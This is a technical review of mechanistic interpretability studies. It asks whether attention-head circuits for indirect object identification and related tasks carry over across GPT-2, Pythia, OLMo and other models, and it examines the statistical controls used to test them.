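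Choosing the best of many heads requires a further correction, the simplest of which is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For a margin of 0.05 with a sample size fixed in advance, testing one head chosen beforehand takes 738 prompts. Testing every head takes 1,732 prompts per head in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, and 2,156 per head in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200. The number of prompts per head grows slowly, so most of the extra testing in a larger model comes from having more heads.

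### A ladder of causal claims

Huang arranges claims about a head in five steps, from correlation to mechanistic role. The table applies them to the name mover L9H9, to a head that a researcher has detected only by its attention pattern, and to the five heads from the copying experiment in GPT-2 Small:

| Claim | L9H9 | Head detected by attention | Huang's five heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation: its activity goes along with the behaviour | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
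| Decodability: its output contains the relevant information | Yes, the name it attends to | Not tested | Not tested |
| Intervention effect: changing it changes the result | Yes | Not tested | Yes, beyond matched controls |
| Task-specific effect: it matters more for this task than for others | Partly tested | Not tested | Not established |
| Mechanistic role: what it reads, computes and passes on | Yes, on IOI prompts | Suggested by the template | Unknown |

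L9H9 is at the top of the ladder because Wang and colleagues traced what determines where it attends, what it copies and how its output reaches the logits. The evidence for the step below is thinner. The three-name prompts separate its role in IOI from general sentence processing, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether ablating it would harm an unrelated task as much. Other hand-validated heads are lower on the ladder, such as L9H0, whose effect in the intact model is barely measurable.

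The initial evidence for an automatically selected head depends on how it was selected. A high induction score supports a correlation. A high score from edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates an intervention effect, which a researcher can then measure by ablating the head on new prompts and comparing the result with matched controls. Among the groups of heads that Xu ablated in Pythia 1B, those that attend to the repeated name have evidence of an intervention effect, but the evidence for those that attend to the correct name remains correlational. Calling the heads that attend to the repeated name S-inhibition heads is a claim about their mechanistic role, which would require path patching to support.

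## Whether the same kinds of heads do the same work in other models

In GPT-2 Small, L9H9 copies names. In GPT-2 Medium, the head with the same label is an induction head, and Pythia 1B has no L9H9 because each of its layers has only eight heads. A head's label gives only its layer and its number within that layer. Reordering the heads in a layer, together with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so training does not favor any particular number for a given function. The particular heads of the IOI circuit therefore cannot carry over to other models, but other models might have the same kinds of heads, such as heads that attend to a name and copy it. They might also use the same algorithm, in which some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name.

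Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond. Their components may perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four as additional evidence.

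Trott tested two of the five on previous-token heads, in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. There were nine versions of each size, differing only in their random starting point. In all of them, attention to the previous token rose sharply after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. The heads' locations were less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Xu similarly found that six versions of a 51-million-parameter model used different induction heads. Trott measured only where heads attend, so the regular timing does not show that they do the same work.

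### The circuit in GPT-2 Medium

In 2023, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, traced the IOI circuit again in GPT-2 Medium. They worked backwards from the logits by path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done. GPT-2 Medium preferred the right name in all 1,000 of their prompts, and they report that every component of the original circuit is active there. These are some of the corresponding heads:

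| Kind | GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | L6H15, L7H2, L9H9 |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | L12H3, L13H4, L13H13 |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | L14H14, L15H14, L16H15, L17H4, L18H5, L19H15 |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | L19H1 |

The kinds of heads appear in the same order in both models, and the S-inhibition heads are just past the middle of each. By Trott's criteria, this is good evidence of shared function and connections, and some evidence of shared relative depth.

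The negative name mover, however, behaves differently. In GPT-2 Small, the two negative name movers lower the logit of the right name. L19H1 also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, but it attends to the second mention of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. A researcher who knew only that L19H1 was a negative name mover would therefore have predicted the wrong sign for its effect. It was the most important head for the logit difference. Merullo and colleagues patched the paths into its queries and found that its attention depends on L16H0, L18H2 and L18H9, a mostly different set from the heads that influence where the name movers attend.

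They then used the IOI account to make a prediction about another task. Each prompt described three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for IOI. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones.

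If these heads steer the name movers as they do in IOI sentences, correcting their attention should correct the answers. Merullo and colleagues forced the three S-inhibition heads and L19H1 to divide their attention between the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%, compared with 81.5% when they corrected only the S-inhibition heads. The gain alone is modest evidence, because the intervention gave the model information about which colours were wrong. The effect on the name movers is more informative, because the intervention didn't alter them directly, yet their attention to the wrong colours fell and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

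### The Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extended the comparison to more model sizes and to different points in training. They used the Pythia models, which suit this comparison because they share their training data and each has 154 saved checkpoints. They measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion.

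They combined three methods:

1. They scored every connection with EAP-IG, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They allowed it at most 5% of the model's connections.
2. They ran functional tests on the heads, such as the copy score for name movers and the repeated-sequence scores for induction and duplicate-token heads.
3. They used path patching to measure how much the heads of each kind affect the next stage of the circuit.

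A head counted as a name mover or copy-suppression head only if it scored above 10% on the relevant functional test and contributed to the logit difference. S-inhibition heads had to pass a causal test in which ablating their position signal lowered the logit difference, reduced the name movers' attention to the right name and increased their attention to the wrong one. Induction and duplicate-token heads needed only an above-average score.

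The result at each stage is a share:

share = absolute effect of the recognised heads / absolute effect of all heads on the same receiver

| Receiver | Recognised heads | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Name movers and copy-suppression heads | Above 70% |
| Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |
| S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Generally above 50% |

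These shares held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and stayed stable through training once the circuit had formed. Pythia 70M did not learn the task. Pythia 160M learned it, but its circuit had no duplicate-token heads, unlike the circuits in the larger models.

This is the best evidence that the algorithm carries over, but the criteria for recognising heads were loose. The name movers in GPT-2 Small had copy scores above 95%, so a threshold of 10% also admits heads that seldom copy. Adding up absolute effects also counts heads that help and heads that hurt in the same way. A share of 70% therefore means that recognised kinds of head account for most of the effect on the logits, but not that each kind pushes in the same direction as in GPT-2 Small.

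Copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference in GPT-2 Small, but Tigges and colleagues found that they raise it in Pythia. Their explanation is that earlier layers in Pythia already predict both names strongly, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. If so, the mechanism is the same in both models but has opposite effects on the task. However, Gupta and colleagues, who studied self-repair in six Pythia models, found that copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference in Pythia too, by about 1.1 in Pythia 410M. Both teams picked these heads with automatic criteria, so they may have picked different ones. The direction of the effect in Pythia is uncertain until someone compares the two lists.

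Circuits tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.72 for IOI and for subject–verb agreement, 0.90 for Greater-Than and 0.60 for a gendered-pronoun task. The IOI correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only six Pythia sizes, between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and six unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation this strong about one time in ten. The smallest of the six models also cannot do the IOI task.

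A circuit can have more heads in a larger model and still make up a smaller share of that model. Pythia 70M has 48 heads in total, while Pythia 2.8B has 1,024. Tigges and colleagues suggest that larger models spread each role over more heads instead of giving each head a narrower role. If so, ablating a fixed number of heads would remove less of the mechanism in a larger model.

Heads also changed roles during training. In Pythia 160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Late in training, L5H9 stopped predicting the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11", while L11H0 began to do more of this. Performance hardly changed in either case. A list of heads can therefore go out of date as a single model trains, while the algorithm stays the same.

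### Four detectors in three models

The main case against transfer comes from Xu, who applied the same four attention-based detectors to three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Xu ablated each group of detected heads and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction, using 500 prompts. The changes are in percentage points:

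| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token | Induction | Name mover | S-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

Ablating previous-token heads did the most damage in Pythia, whereas in OLMo it was S-inhibition heads and in OLMoE it was name movers. Xu concludes that the procedure carries over to new models but the circuit it finds does not, and that it is a mistake at this scale to look for a single circuit behind an ability.

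The reliability of these differences depends partly on the number of random controls. Xu first compared each group with a single random set of heads from the same layers. For OLMo's S-inhibition heads, ablating that random set happened to raise accuracy by 5 points, and Xu described the contrast as infinite. With ten random sets, ablation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, which reduced the contrast to 4.8 times.

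A ratio is a poor measure here in any case, because it becomes enormous whenever the control is close to zero. The distance between the two effects, divided by the standard deviation of the random sets, is more stable:

| Model and detector | Effect | Ten random sets | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, name mover | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | +1.1 |
| Pythia 1B, S-inhibition | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −3.9 |
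| OLMo 1B, name mover | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.8 |
| OLMo 1B, S-inhibition | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −2.7 |
| OLMoE, name mover | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | −3.4 |
| OLMoE, S-inhibition | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 | +0.9 |

Xu reports a 34-fold contrast for OLMoE's name movers, but by this measure it is no stronger than the 7.4-fold contrast Xu reports for Pythia's S-inhibition heads. Ten random sets also cannot give a p-value below 0.09.

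Pythia and OLMo look more alike in this table than Xu's conclusion suggests. Ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered their accuracy by 33 and 32 points, far more than the average control did in either model. In OLMoE, the same ablation left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Heads that attend to the repeated name therefore affect accuracy or the logit difference in all three models.

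Accuracy is especially hard to interpret for OLMoE. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.6% of prompts, but the right name was its top prediction in only 58.6%, because other words often outranked both names. Ablating the previous-token heads could raise accuracy by 26 points just by making those other words less likely, without changing how the model chooses between the names.

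Xu's table of ten-set controls omits the largest effect, the loss of 82 points in Pythia. Previous-token heads tend to be in early layers, where removing almost any heads can do general damage. In OLMo, for example, ablating random sets of five heads from layer 0 lowered accuracy on continuing a series by 57.5 points on average. However, ablating the same previous-token heads in Pythia did not reduce accuracy on the Greater-Than task, so those heads are not necessary for every task.

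### What a "primary" group of heads means

A large effect from previous-token heads does not by itself imply a different algorithm. The GPT-2 Small circuit also contains previous-token heads, which feed into the induction heads, which feed into the S-inhibition heads. Ablating an early stage of a circuit can disrupt every stage after it, whereas ablating some heads in a late stage may do little if other heads can take their place.

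Xu describes name movers as primary in GPT-2 Small, but ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only about 5%, because other heads compensated. Under Xu's procedure, the best-validated heads in the original circuit might also have seemed unimportant. Xu found that ablating the name-mover candidates does not hurt Pythia, but they could still do the same work as the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Alternatively, the detector may have chosen the wrong heads, since its selection does not depend on what a head writes.

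The models seem to differ in how much they need previous-token heads, and the original circuit suggests a possible reason. In GPT-2 Small, duplicate-token heads find the first mention of the repeated name directly, without previous-token heads. A model that relies mainly on this direct route could lose its previous-token heads without much harm, as OLMo did. However, ablating Pythia's detected induction heads lowered its score by only 1 point, which counts against this explanation because those heads should have been part of the route that failed without previous-token heads. The detector's threshold may have excluded some induction heads that matter, and nobody has yet traced the path from the previous-token heads in Pythia 1B to the answer.

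Xu also tested Greater-Than, continuing a series, and matching people to the cities they live in. Across the four tasks and three models, no two of the 12 combinations had the same primary group with a similar effect size. That definition of agreement is strict, and if effect size is ignored, previous-token heads were the primary group in five of the 12, including three of the four tasks in OLMoE. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build many abilities on previous-token heads, but notes that the evidence comes from one such model.

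The city task shows more clearly that a detector adjusted for one model can fail in another. Each prompt named two people and their cities, then asked for one person's city. In Pythia, ablating the five heads that best fitted the template raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text, and Xu argues that the signal they add interferes with the task. When Xu excluded such heads and took the next best five, ablation lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, as expected of heads that help. In OLMo, the same exclusion removed the heads that help, and ablating the remaining candidates lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Xu recommends ablating each candidate separately to see whether it helps or interferes.

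### Whether GPT-2 Small can do the task

GPT-2 Small was the only model where the detectors' choices could have been checked against hand labels, but Xu did not run the detectors on it because it appeared to fail the task. It ranked the right name above the wrong one in only 57% of Xu's prompts, little better than chance, and the right name was its top prediction in 13%. Wang and colleagues found that the same model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts.

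Other results support the higher figure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small reached 79.7% accuracy on the task. This may be below 99.3% because the right name had to score higher than every other word, not just the wrong name. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.8% accuracy from a pruned circuit in GPT-2. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia 160M, which has as many heads as GPT-2 Small, learns the task. Xu's sentences are very similar to the originals, so they should not be much harder.

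The format of the prompts may be the cause. Xu's template is printed with a space after the final "to". GPT-2 normally treats a space as the beginning of the next word, so " Mary", including the space, is one token. If the prompt already ends in a space, that token no longer fits, and the model has to continue in an unusual way.

One weakness of this explanation is that the three larger models also attach spaces to the following word, yet they preferred the right name in at least 99.6% of the prompts. Either a stray space affects them much less, or the space is only in the printed template and not in the prompts that Xu ran. Another possible cause is that GPT-2 splits some of the names into several tokens. Xu chose names that are single tokens for the three larger models, but does not mention checking them for GPT-2. The paper reports no run that would distinguish these explanations, so the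 cause of the 57% remains unknown.

The discrepancy means that Xu's claim that the task only becomes solvable at about a billion parameters is wrong, and that the detectors have not passed the most obvious test of whether they find name movers and S-inhibition heads. It does not undermine the baselines of the three larger models, which give the right name a clearly higher probability than the wrong one.

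### How far the two studies conflict

Pythia 1B lies within the range of models that Tigges and colleagues examined, so their results and Xu's may seem to contradict each other about the same model. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and copy-suppression heads account for most of the direct effect on the logits. Xu found that ablating name-mover candidates does no harm. But the two studies selected and tested heads in different ways:

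| | Tigges and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of name movers | What the head writes, and its effect | Where the head attends |
| Number of heads | All that pass the threshold | Top five |
| Intervention | Path patching | Ablation, with later layers free to respond |
| Replacement value | Output on a prompt with the other name as the subject | Average over the batch of prompts |
| Outcome | Share of the effect on the next stage | Change in accuracy |

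Both results can be true, because a head can contribute strongly to the logits and still be dispensable if other heads make up for its loss. Tigges and colleagues also stopped at the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads and did not measure a share for previous-token heads, so the largest effect that Xu found neither follows from their account nor contradicts it.

The replacement values may also explain part of the difference, because the comparison prompt determines which heads an intervention can reveal. Wang and colleagues switched to prompts without repeated names because an average over IOI sentences preserves the information that one name is repeated. If Xu averaged over IOI sentences, this could be one reason why ablating induction heads lowered performance by no more than 3 points in any of the three models.

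Researchers still disagree about what they may assume in advance about a new model. The Pythia and GPT-2 Medium results make it reasonable to look for name movers, S-inhibition heads and heads that detect repetition in a new model of similar design. Xu's results show that a head of one of these types may not matter for the task, and that the size of each group's effect can differ greatly between models of the same size. Between them, Merullo and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues tested the full algorithm in two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. The evidence for OLMo and OLMoE consists of attention patterns and group ablations, without the path patching that would show how the groups connect.

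The conflict may come from the choice of heads, the choice of test, or both. Running Xu's ablations on the heads that Tigges and colleagues identified in Pythia 1B, and path patching on Xu's candidate heads, would show how much each choice contributes.

### The largest circuit traced by hand

Most researchers who traced the IOI circuit step by step, as the original study did, have worked on small models such as GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters). Tigges and colleagues reached 2.8 billion parameters by relying mainly on automatic scores and inspecting some heads by hand.

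The largest model in which researchers have traced a circuit largely by hand appears to be Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. A smaller model would not have been suitable, because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 68% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

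They first calculated what each head and MLP adds directly to the logit of the correct letter. 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When they patched in the activations of all 45 from a run on another question, the model gave that question's answer with most of its normal accuracy. They then sorted the heads by hand into four groups according to where they attend. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attends to the letter of the correct answer and copies it.

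Working backwards, the team found heads in Chinchilla, such as L24H18, that carry information from the text of the right answer to the last token, where it directs the correct-letter heads. Similarly, some heads in the IOI circuit determine where to direct the attention of other heads, which copy what is there. The resemblance is loose, since the Chinchilla heads direct attention towards the right answer and S-inhibition heads direct it away from the wrong one. On the coloured-objects task, Merullo and colleagues found heads of the Chinchilla type in GPT-2 Medium instead of working S-inhibition heads.

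The Chinchilla circuit has been validated less completely than the IOI circuit. Lieberum and colleagues present the earlier stages as preliminary and some of the connections as hypotheses. Their suspicion that the correct-letter heads pick out the "Nth item in a list", whatever its label, also proved only partly right. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the features they had identified recovered only between a third and a half of the loss in performance. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

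Lieberum and colleagues traced one task in one model, so their study cannot show whether different models use the same heads for the same task. Xu nevertheless cites it as evidence that they use different heads. The study does show that the basic tools, such as patching and inspecting attention patterns, still work at 70 billion parameters.

Labour is the main obstacle to doing this more often. Haider and colleagues note that manual tracing takes so much effort and expertise that it is hard to apply to larger models. Their automatic pruning method can run on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor, but it identifies a set of components without determining what each one does. Trott argues that such tools do not make generalisation unnecessary, because researchers who searched every new model would still need a way to describe how two of the resulting circuits are alike.

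## Comparing model sizes when only one model has a hand-validated circuit

A study that uses hand-labeled heads for GPT-2 Small and automatically detected heads for every larger model changes both the model size and the method of choosing heads. If ablating the chosen heads does less damage in the larger model, that model may depend less on the mechanism, or the detector may have missed some of the heads that carry it out. Running more prompts gives a more precise measurement of the damage but does not distinguish between these explanations.

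### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a smaller and a larger model each have ten heads that matter for a task. Each head contributes 0.3 logits, and the effects add up, with no self-repair. The researcher has a hand-validated list of all ten heads in the smaller model, and a detector that finds only six of the ten in the larger one.

| Model | Selection | Relevant heads found | Measured drop |
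|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | By hand | 10 of 10 | 3.0 |
| Larger | Detector | 6 of 10 | 1.8 |
| Smaller | Detector | 6 of 10 | 1.8 |

In the first two rows, the larger model seems 40% less dependent on the mechanism than the smaller one, although both depend on it equally. Running the detector on the smaller model as well gives 1.8 for both.

This repair works only if the detector misses as many heads in the larger model as in the smaller one. The measured drop is

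drop = N · e · r

where N is the number of relevant heads, e is the effect of each and r is the share that the detector finds. Dividing one model's drop by the other's cancels r only if r is the same in both. These are some ways it could go wrong:

| Found in smaller model | Found in larger model | Measured drops | Apparent result | True result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2.7 and 1.8 | Larger model 33% less dependent | No difference |
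| 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.2 and 1.8 | Larger model 50% more dependent | No difference |
| 6 of 10 | 6 of 15 | 1.8 and 1.8 | No difference | Larger model 50% more dependent |

A detector can also select heads that don't belong in the circuit. Ablating an irrelevant head has no effect, but ablating a head that works against the right answer offsets part of the drop from ablating the correct heads. For example, if ablating the six correct heads lowers the logit difference by 1.8, and the detector also selects two heads that each reduce it by 0.3, ablating all eight lowers it by only 1.2, assuming the effects add.

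### Whether detectors miss the same share in every model

Detectors miss some hand-validated heads, and the share they miss depends on the kind of head. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compared attention scores in GPT-2 Small with the hand labels. All the hand-labelled previous-token heads scored highly enough to keep their label, but only two of the four induction heads did (L5H5 and L6H9). *The Communication Map of a Transformer* lists the five heads in GPT-2 Small that best fit the induction pattern, including those two.

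Merullo and colleagues traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium too, which allows a small test of whether this share is stable. The five best-fitting heads in that model include two of the three induction heads they listed, L7H2 and L9H9, but not L6H15. Two out of four and two out of three could come from equal detection rates or from very different ones.

The share can vary even between models of the same size. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model several times from different random starting points to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, and looked for heads whose output became much more varied as the model learned the task. This method identified four heads in layer 0 in one version and four heads in layers 6 and 7 in another. Ablating the four heads identified in the second version lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, but ablating the same four layer-0 heads as in the first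 version lowered it about as much, to 25.1%. The method had apparently missed half of the second version's important heads, although Xu did not ablate other layer-0 heads in that version for comparison.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues used hand labels for one model and detected heads for eight others in the same study. Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for heads that become more important once a chosen "primary" set of heads is gone. It ablates each remaining head twice, in the intact model and in the model without the primary set, and calculates

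growth = E(z_S − z_S,u) − E(z₀ − z_u)

Here z₀ is the intact model's logits, z_u the logits without head u, z_S the logits without the primary set S, and z_S,u the logits without either. E measures the size of a change as

E(v) = Σ p(w) · (v(w) − v̄)²

averaged over prompts, where v(w) is the change in word w's logit, p(w) is the word's probability in the intact model and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. A change that shifts every logit equally therefore counts as zero.

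Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablating a backup head has an effect of 0.01 in the intact model and 0.30 once the primary heads are removed, while ablating a generally useful head has an effect of 0.50 in both states. Measuring either state alone ranks the useful head first, but ranking by the increase between states puts the backup head first, because its effect grows by 0.29 and the useful head's doesn't grow. Scoring 141 heads in GPT-2 Small this way takes 284 passes over the prompts, two for each head and two shared by all of them.

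For GPT-2 Small, the primary set was the three hand-validated name movers. Gong and colleagues tested how well each score separated the eight documented backup heads from the rest. The result is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP*, the best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
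| Ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The result depended on which heads were removed. It fell to 0.40 on average with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen from similar depths because removing them did similar damage. Supplying only one of the three name movers was enough to keep it at 0.94.

Despite the score of 0.941, the top eight heads in the ranking included only four of the eight documented backups on average. Ranking heads by their attention from the last token to the right name scored slightly higher, at 0.96, and needed no ablation, but it requires knowing what name movers attend to. The documented list is also imperfect, because its cut-off is arbitrary. To test the selected heads directly, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not compensate.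 The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. It fell by only 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups instead, so some unlisted heads probably also compensate.

### The same method without hand labels

The eight other models range from Pythia 160M to Llama 3.1 8B, and none has documented backups. Gong and colleagues therefore changed the task to predicting repeated random tokens. They took the four heads with the strongest induction pattern as the primary set, used conditional co-ablation to choose ten more, and measured how far the log-probability of the right token fell when all 14 were gone. They divided this fall by the average fall when ten random heads replaced the ten chosen ones, so 1 means no better than random. The last column uses the ten heads with the next-strongest induction pattern:

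| Model | Conditional co-ablation | AtP* | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia 410M | 6.57 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 4.98 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 4.60 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.46 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.80 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| Average over families | 6.70 | 6.86 | 3.75 |

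Conditional co-ablation beat random heads in all eight models and the next induction heads in five. Beating random heads was not difficult. Gong and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the ten heads in each model, and only one of the 48 results was below 1. Conditional co-ablation has a higher average than the next induction heads only because of Qwen. Without Qwen, conditional co-ablation averages 3.55 and the next induction heads average 3.77.

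AtP* did far worse than conditional co-ablation on GPT-2 Small but about equally well here. The advantage of conditional co-ablation may be specific to the IOI backups, or this test may be unable to detect it. A backup head is unimportant until other heads fail, but any head whose removal hurts performance scores well on this test, even if it was important all along.

The two halves of the study support different claims. On GPT-2 Small, the method ranks independently identified backup heads far above most others. In the other models, it finds heads that matter more for induction than random heads do. Gong and colleagues do not use this contrast to compare model sizes, and doing so would be a mistake because the task, the measure of success and the source of the labels all change along with the model.

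The figures for the eight models also don't show how backup changes with size, because the fall in log-probability includes the damage from losing the four primary heads. If removing ten chosen heads adds 3 units of damage and removing ten random heads adds none, the ratio of the two falls is 4 when the primary heads account for 1 unit and 1.5 when they account for 6. So a model whose primary heads matter more will get a lower ratio even if the other ten matter just as much. Running the repeated-token test on GPT-2 Small as well, and reporting the damage from the primary heads separately, would better connect the two halves of the comparison.

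### Controls run out as the selected group grows

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* shows a problem with testing large groups of detected heads. It finds the groups from the model's weights, by measuring how well what one head writes matches what a later head reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the earlier head writes to the residual stream, R is a matrix through which the later head reads from it, and ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix. The method links pairs of heads with unusually high values and divides the resulting network into groups. The study then ablated the group that held most of the model's five best-fitting induction heads, and measured how much of the model's gain from repeated text disappeared:

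| Model | Heads in group | Share of all heads | Five induction heads ablated | Whole group ablated | Layer-matched control | Control from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 | 21% | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 | 12% | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 | 26% | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 | 17% | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
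| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 43% | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A layer-matched control can avoid the selected heads only if they make up at most half of the heads in each layer. In Pythia 2.8B, they make up more than half in 17 of the 32 layers, so the control had to include 222 of them, which was half of the control. The control destroyed 90.5% of the gain, almost as much as the selected heads did. Because of the overlap, this figure cannot show whether the selected heads matter more than other heads.

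The random sets in the last column avoid this overlap because they are drawn without regard to layer. Ablating 443 of the 581 heads outside the group destroyed only 2.9% of the gain, the median of five such sets. But these heads come from different layers, on average, than the group's heads, so the group's effect could partly depend on which layers its heads are in. Any two of the five sets also share at least 305 heads, so comparing them gives little information about how much the result varies.

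The difficulty depends more on the size of the group than on the size of the model. GPT-2 Medium has more than twice as many heads as GPT-2 Small, but its group is a smaller share of the model and both controls work well. Small models can also have poor controls. In GPT-Neo 125M, ablating random heads from outside the group destroyed 63.5% of the gain, and the paper treats that model as a caveat rather than evidence. Still, a detection rule that selects hundreds of heads in larger models will often leave too few other heads for a fair comparison.

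### What to hold constant

The same table shows how much the conclusion depends on the number of heads ablated. From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large, the effect of ablating the five best-fitting heads falls from 60.8% to 3.6%, but the effect of ablating the whole group doesn't fall. Neither comparison ablates the same share of heads in both models.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads in every model. The average induction score of these heads fell as models grew, although the highest single score rose slightly, so a constant share can include weaker induction heads in larger models. Heads also differ in size between models. Pythia 1B has 128 heads that each compute 256 numbers per token, while the smaller Pythia 410M has 384 heads that each compute 64. The top 2% is therefore about three heads in Pythia 1B and about eight in Pythia 410M.

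Applying the share within each layer can also select heads from layers that have no induction heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) used the same rule on models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, ablating the top 2% of heads in every layer and comparing them with the same number of random heads per layer. In a layer with fewer than 50 heads, 2% is less than one head, so in models of this size the rule probably selects one head from each layer.

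With a constant score threshold, the number of heads selected depends on how many fit the pattern. The threshold that Xu carried over from Pythia 410M still captured nearly all of the ablation effect in larger models, but a threshold based on chance gave less consistent results. It required a head's induction score to exceed 99% of its model's scores for random positions, and it selected 25.8% of the heads in Pythia 1B but only 4.7% in OLMo 1B, although the two models are about the same size.

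Xu also reports that 17–19% of heads have identifiable specialised roles in models from 124 to 410 million parameters, while the circuits for particular abilities contain only 3 to 11 heads. The first figure gives limited support for assuming a constant share across model sizes, because the procedure partly guarantees similar shares. Xu examined only the top 20.8% of heads in each model (30 of 144 in the two smaller models and 80 of 384 in the largest) and counted how many fitted a known pattern, so the share could not have exceeded 20.8% in any model.

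Researchers can instead hold the damage constant and count how many heads it takes. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, ablated heads one after another, starting with the most harmful, until 80% of the performance on a task was gone. This needs no hand labels or attention templates. The numbers of heads for three Pythia models were:

| Model | IOI | Facts that the model knows | Facts that all three models know |
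|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 4 | 93 |

Factual recall seems to become far more concentrated as models grow when each model is tested on the facts it can recall. If every model is tested on the same facts, the number of components involved falls and then rises. Larger models can recall more facts, so testing each model on the facts it can recall changes the prompts along with the model size.

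Venkatesh found much lower counts in Qwen 2.5 models, where removing one head was enough for the IOI task at all three sizes. Venkatesh attributes the low counts to the models' design, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Ablating a shared set in the 7-billion-parameter model affects seven heads at once, so a count of one is not comparable with a count of one in Pythia. Venkatesh acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate the effect of sharing from other differences between the two families, such as training data.

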